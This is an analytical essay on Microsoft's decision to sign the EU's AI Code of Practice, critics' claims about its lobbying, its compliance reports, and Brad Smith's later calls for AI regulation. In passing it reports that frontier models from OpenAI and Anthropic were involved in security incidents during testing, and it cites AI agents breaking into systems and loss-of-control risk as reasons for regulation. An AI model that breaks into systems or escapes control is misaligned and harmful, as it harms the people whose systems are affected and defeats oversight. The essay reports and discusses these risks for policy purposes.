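Microsoft signed within two weeks of the interview. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported the signature on 31 July, two days before the duties for model providers began to apply. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI was still the only partial signatory, and Meta was not on the list. As a full signatory, Microsoft accepted all three chapters, including the external assessment it had wanted to make optional.

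OpenAI and Mistral had probably only announced that they would sign the Code when Reuters reported on 18 July that they "have signed the code". Almost two weeks later, MLex wrote that Microsoft "has signed" but that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google had "confirmed their commitment". Google's announcement, at least, was in the future tense, so it had only promised to sign. Microsoft may therefore have been only slightly behind the companies that Reuters described as signatories when Smith said it would "likely" sign.

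Google signed the Code despite public reservations. It said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first had. But it worried that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe, particularly through departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Microsoft had raised copyright and trade secrets in its own papers. Google's signature is further evidence that a company could share much of Meta's criticism and still sign.

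The Commission gave companies practical reasons to sign the Code. It said that signatories would have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that proved their compliance in other ways. In its guidelines of 18 July, it warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying. Signatories also gained regular contact with the regulator through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. The taskforce offered Microsoft the direct engagement with the office that Smith had just praised, and Meta gave up that benefit by refusing to sign.

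## How have observers read Microsoft's stance, and what has happened since it signed?

Outside observers have written much more about Microsoft's lobbying over the Code than about its reasons for signing. The most detailed criticism is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules. The two groups published it in spring 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final text, so it covers Microsoft's influence on the drafts but not its decision to sign.

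Microsoft may have signed for friendlier reasons. One possibility is that it wants to cooperate with regulators, which is roughly Smith's own account. Another is that it needs to look reliable to the European companies and governments it sells to, though this is a guess based on who its customers are. Neither explanation seems to have a prominent independent defender.

### The case that Microsoft weakened the Code from inside

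Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to get a weaker Code. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but only model providers could attend special workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Microsoft, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list.

Everyone else had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants could upvote them. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. Sources told the two groups that participants never received the minutes of the providers' workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-speech organisation Article 19 said only minor changes were possible by then.

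There is a reasonable case for meeting model providers separately, since they know most about how they test their models and would have to carry out the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the two groups that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act did not require the AI Office to involve civil society. This reasoning is a fair defence of the workshops, but it does not justify withholding the minutes.

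The two groups also object to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot. It received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments leaves some room for influence, but the two groups give no example of Wavestone using it in Microsoft's favour.

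The Observatory and LobbyControl's best evidence comes from the lobby papers. Microsoft and Google used identical words to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the systemic risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones. The change appeared in the third draft. The two groups conclude that the competitors coordinated their positions. That is likely, although both companies could have copied the wording from a trade association.

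The change matters because the third draft required providers to consider an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Suppose a very capable model gives lower ratings to CVs with foreign names. A much smaller model might do the same, so the provider could argue that the bias has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities and leave it out of the assessment. The final Code also does not include discrimination among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

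On copyright, Microsoft and Google complained that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof". The drafters then dropped a duty to run copyright checks on third-party datasets and instead required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them.

The final Code did not meet Microsoft's main requests, as it should have if the company had largely controlled the outcome. The chairs kept external assessment and harmful manipulation despite Microsoft's objections. A more modest version of the argument fits better. An unnamed civil society representative told the two groups that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". This is close to what happened, and that approach would give some bargaining power to any company whose signature mattered. Microsoft did not have to threaten to refuse, because Meta had already done so and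 Google had cast doubt on its participation.

### Do the rules protect Microsoft from smaller rivals?

Another suspicion is that Microsoft supports regulation because it can afford to comply. A compliance team that costs a few million euros a year would be a negligible expense for Microsoft but could ruin a start-up. The Business Index's *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article, asks whether the company is "quietly building a moat". No credible observer seems to have developed this suspicion into an argument about the Act or the Code.

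Microsoft's own lobbying is the best evidence against the suspicion that it supports regulation to burden smaller rivals. In October 2023 it wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models, which would have exempted most small developers from the model rules. A company trying to burden those developers would have asked for broader coverage. The suspicion fits Smith's support for licensing highly capable models somewhat better, but the main competitors there are companies such as Google and Anthropic, which can also afford the legal costs.

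### What Microsoft has published under the Code

Microsoft's fullest public account of its compliance is its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on 1 September 2026. Smith co-leads the internal council that oversees the company's responsible AI programme, but Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote the foreword.

The report is neutral about the Act. It says the law is "moving into enforcement" and that uncertainty remains about interpretation, timelines and how the rules of different jurisdictions fit together. One sentence raises both the concern that "overly broad or prescriptive regulation" could slow innovation and the concern that gaps in regulation could undermine trust. The report does not link either concern to a particular article of the Act.

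Microsoft describes itself as one of the first providers to release a general-purpose model in the EU under the Code. The model, MAI-Image-1, generates images from text, and Microsoft published a data summary and a model card for it. In 2023 Microsoft opposed a narrower disclosure duty, but it now presents publishing its training summary as a benefit to customers, listing it under "providing clarity and confidence for customers".

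This is good evidence that Microsoft has begun to comply, but it covers only a small part of what Microsoft promised. The detailed documentation required by the Transparency chapter goes to the AI Office on request, so outsiders cannot check its quality. Complying is also easier for an image generator than for a leading language model. Microsoft describes its newer MAI-Thinking-1 as a general-purpose model with reasoning abilities, so it needs its own training summary if Microsoft offers it in the EU. Phi-4 was on the market before August 2025, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to make it comply.

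The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a framework for managing systemic risk. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, before the Code was finished. The framework explains how the company tracks and reduces dangerous capabilities in advanced models, such as those someone could misuse to threaten national security. In early 2026 Microsoft revised it to "align with emerging regulatory requirements", adding information on red teaming and risk modelling and clarifying how it tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation.

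The report does not name the requirements behind this revision, but the revision closely matches the Code. Loss of control and harmful manipulation are two of the four risks that signatories must assess, and Microsoft had wanted manipulation removed from the list less than a year earlier. This counts against the strongest version of the criticism by the Observatory and LobbyControl, since a Code that Microsoft had emptied of content would hardly have led it to explain its approach to manipulation.

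It is less clear how much changed inside the company. Microsoft says that the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" but give more transparency about existing practice. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that it updated the framework "to address loss of control risks", which sounds like a substantive change. If the first, more cautious description is right, the Code has affected Microsoft's disclosures more than its practices.

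Crampton's post announcing the report, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), mentions neither the Act nor the Code. It names government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore as partners in AI evaluation, but no EU body. The omission may just reflect the AI Office's role, because an authority that can fine Microsoft is not an obvious research partner. Still, the list shows that Microsoft was looking to these institutes for help with testing some weeks before Smith publicly praised the British one.

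### What Microsoft lobbied for after signing

Microsoft continued to lobby on the Act after it signed the Code. The August 2026 version of its entry in the German lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists three papers on the Act that Microsoft sent to the federal digital ministry after August 2025. One is from October 2025 and two from March 2026, while the EU was negotiating the Digital Omnibus. The entry gives the papers' dates, lengths and recipients, but describes Microsoft's aims only in general terms, such as a sensible division of responsibility between providers and users and practicable rules on watermarking.

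Microsoft also registered an item under the Omnibus name, but it concerns data protection law rather than the AI Act. The Commission proposed two sets of amendments in November 2025, one for the AI Act and one mainly for data and privacy rules. According to Lobbyregister's *EU-Digitalomnibus Vorschlag der EU-Kommission* (2026), Microsoft's main aim was to modernise data protection law without changing the basic structure of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The full entry also lists simpler electronic privacy rules and more legal certainty for transferring data abroad as aims.

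The register therefore contains no stated request by Microsoft to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, but this does not prove that it made none. The register covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, not of Brussels, and any of the three papers on the Act could have raised the subject. Microsoft also belongs to 50 associations and networks listed in the entry, including the digital industry association Bitkom, and says it helps associations write their position papers.

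Microsoft's position on enforcement is much better documented. Germany needed a law to give its authorities powers under the Act, and in a position paper on the bill, Microsoft (2026) asked for tighter limits on how they could use those powers. The paper concerns AI systems, not the AI Office's supervision of models. But national authorities would normally supervise some of Microsoft's most important products, the assistants built on OpenAI's models.

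Microsoft accepted that most of the powers came from EU law. Its objections were to the way Germany planned to apply them:

- officials could inspect running AI systems remotely, and Microsoft wanted them to agree the scope and the security of the connection with the operator first;
- officials could demand data wherever a company stored it, and Microsoft wanted security standards for such requests, partly because they might conflict with other countries' laws;
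- authorities could bring in outside technical helpers, and Microsoft wanted these to meet the same confidentiality and security rules as the authorities' own staff;
- several authorities could investigate one provider at the same time, and Microsoft wanted one of them to take the lead.

These requests are mostly reasonable. An outside contractor with access to a bank's data should meet the same standards as an official, and a company gains nothing from answering the same question three times. Requiring prior agreement for remote access is more doubtful because an operator could use the discussions to delay an inspection.

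The most important request concerned orders by BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, to restrict or withdraw an AI system. Under the bill, these would take effect at once, even if the provider challenged them in court. Microsoft wanted orders to take effect immediately only where there was a genuine and immediate risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In other cases, an appeal would suspend the order. For example, if BaFin found a credit-scoring system unreliable and poorly documented but could not show that it discriminated, banks could keep using it under Microsoft's proposal while the case went through the courts. Microsoft argued that a sudden withdrawal could disrupt many customers.

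The Observatory and LobbyControl would probably see this paper as a continuation of Microsoft's earlier lobbying, and it does resemble that lobbying, in which the company accepts a rule and then tries to limit how much outsiders can see and how quickly they can act. But the paper does not show that Microsoft signed the code in bad faith, because signing a code on general-purpose models did not commit it to supporting every national enforcement power.

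### Smith's statements from 2025 to 2026

Smith's public remarks in this period were about broader subjects than the Code. In Brussels on 30 April 2025, three months before Microsoft signed, he announced five commitments to Europe. They included expanding Microsoft's European data-centre capacity by 40% over two years and going to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services there. He also said Microsoft complied with European laws even when it disagreed with them. European governments were worried at the time about depending on American technology, so Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to reassure them.

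Kipker, a professor who specialises in cybersecurity law, responded to Smith's promises of free cybersecurity, data protection and digital sovereignty in *Microsoft's gift of billions is a Trojan horse for Europe*, an opinion piece for a German technology site. Kipker agreed that the aims were important but did not trust the promises. heise online's *Microsoft's sovereignty debacle* reported that, at a French hearing, Microsoft could not guarantee under oath that it would never hand European customers' data to American authorities. That problem concerns US law rather than the AI Act, but it shows that even a sincere promise from Smith may depend on things Microsoft does not control.

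In February 2026 Smith appeared to play down the need for legislation. Hersey (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* that Smith said at the India AI Impact Summit that AI companies can act responsibly on matters like child safety and jobs whether or not a law requires it. But a company can know what is right without a law and still fail to do it, particularly if its competitors save money by not doing it.

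By July, Smith was complaining about a lack of rules in Washington. Stan reported in *Brad Smith* (2026) that the US government had made abrupt export-control moves affecting Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, quotes Smith describing the result as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". His complaint implies a preference for published rules with fixed dates, like those of the AI Act. The Omnibus came into force later that month and changed the Act's own dates.

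Smith's clearest call for regulation since 2023 came in a BBC podcast released on 11 October. He said that voluntary pledges, such as a recent accord at the White House, were a good step but no longer enough. *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026) describes his three measures. An emergency brake would cover AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, much as in his 2023 essay. A legal duty to report incidents would ensure that victims find out when an AI agent has broken into their systems. The third measure, which he called the most important, concerned whether government evaluators should approve frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release.

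Two days later, in Dublin, Smith told reporters that industry and governments must "act with urgency", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. These incidents may explain much of the change in tone since February. Smith's subject had also changed, from child safety and jobs in February to the security of frontier models in October.

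### What the October remarks imply about the EU's approach

Smith does not seem to have commented directly on the AI Act or the Code in 2026, so his current opinion of them can only be inferred.

Smith appears to want more pre-release approval than the EU requires. Neither the Act nor the Code makes a provider wait for an official to approve a release, even of a model with systemic risk. He compared AI with passenger aircraft, which need certification before they carry passengers. His other comparison, with washing machines, supports him less well, because in the EU manufacturers generally certify household appliances themselves.

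His remarks are also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's April 2025 paper, which opposed mandatory external assessment. Smith may have changed his mind, or he may have objected only to who would do the testing, because he trusts government institutes more than private evaluators. The second explanation fits his praise for Britain's AI Security Institute, which he said had the strongest technical capability in the world for testing AI models.

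Smith wanted Britain to lead on global rules partly because of this institute. Microsoft discloses in *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith* that Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, now advises the company. This is relevant, but Sunak no longer runs the government that funds the institute, and Smith had other reasons for choosing Britain. He said that people in Washington do not look at London the way they look at Brussels, and called this a strength.

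This was a remark about American politics, not about the quality of EU law. Someone who thought the Act was excellent could still conclude that Washington would never copy it. The US government had opposed the Code before it was finished. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a Bloomberg report from April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. But ten weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, Smith also said that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI. He was probably thinking of the world as a whole, but he still left out the most extensive AI law in force, which suggests that he does not see it as the model for the global rules he wants.
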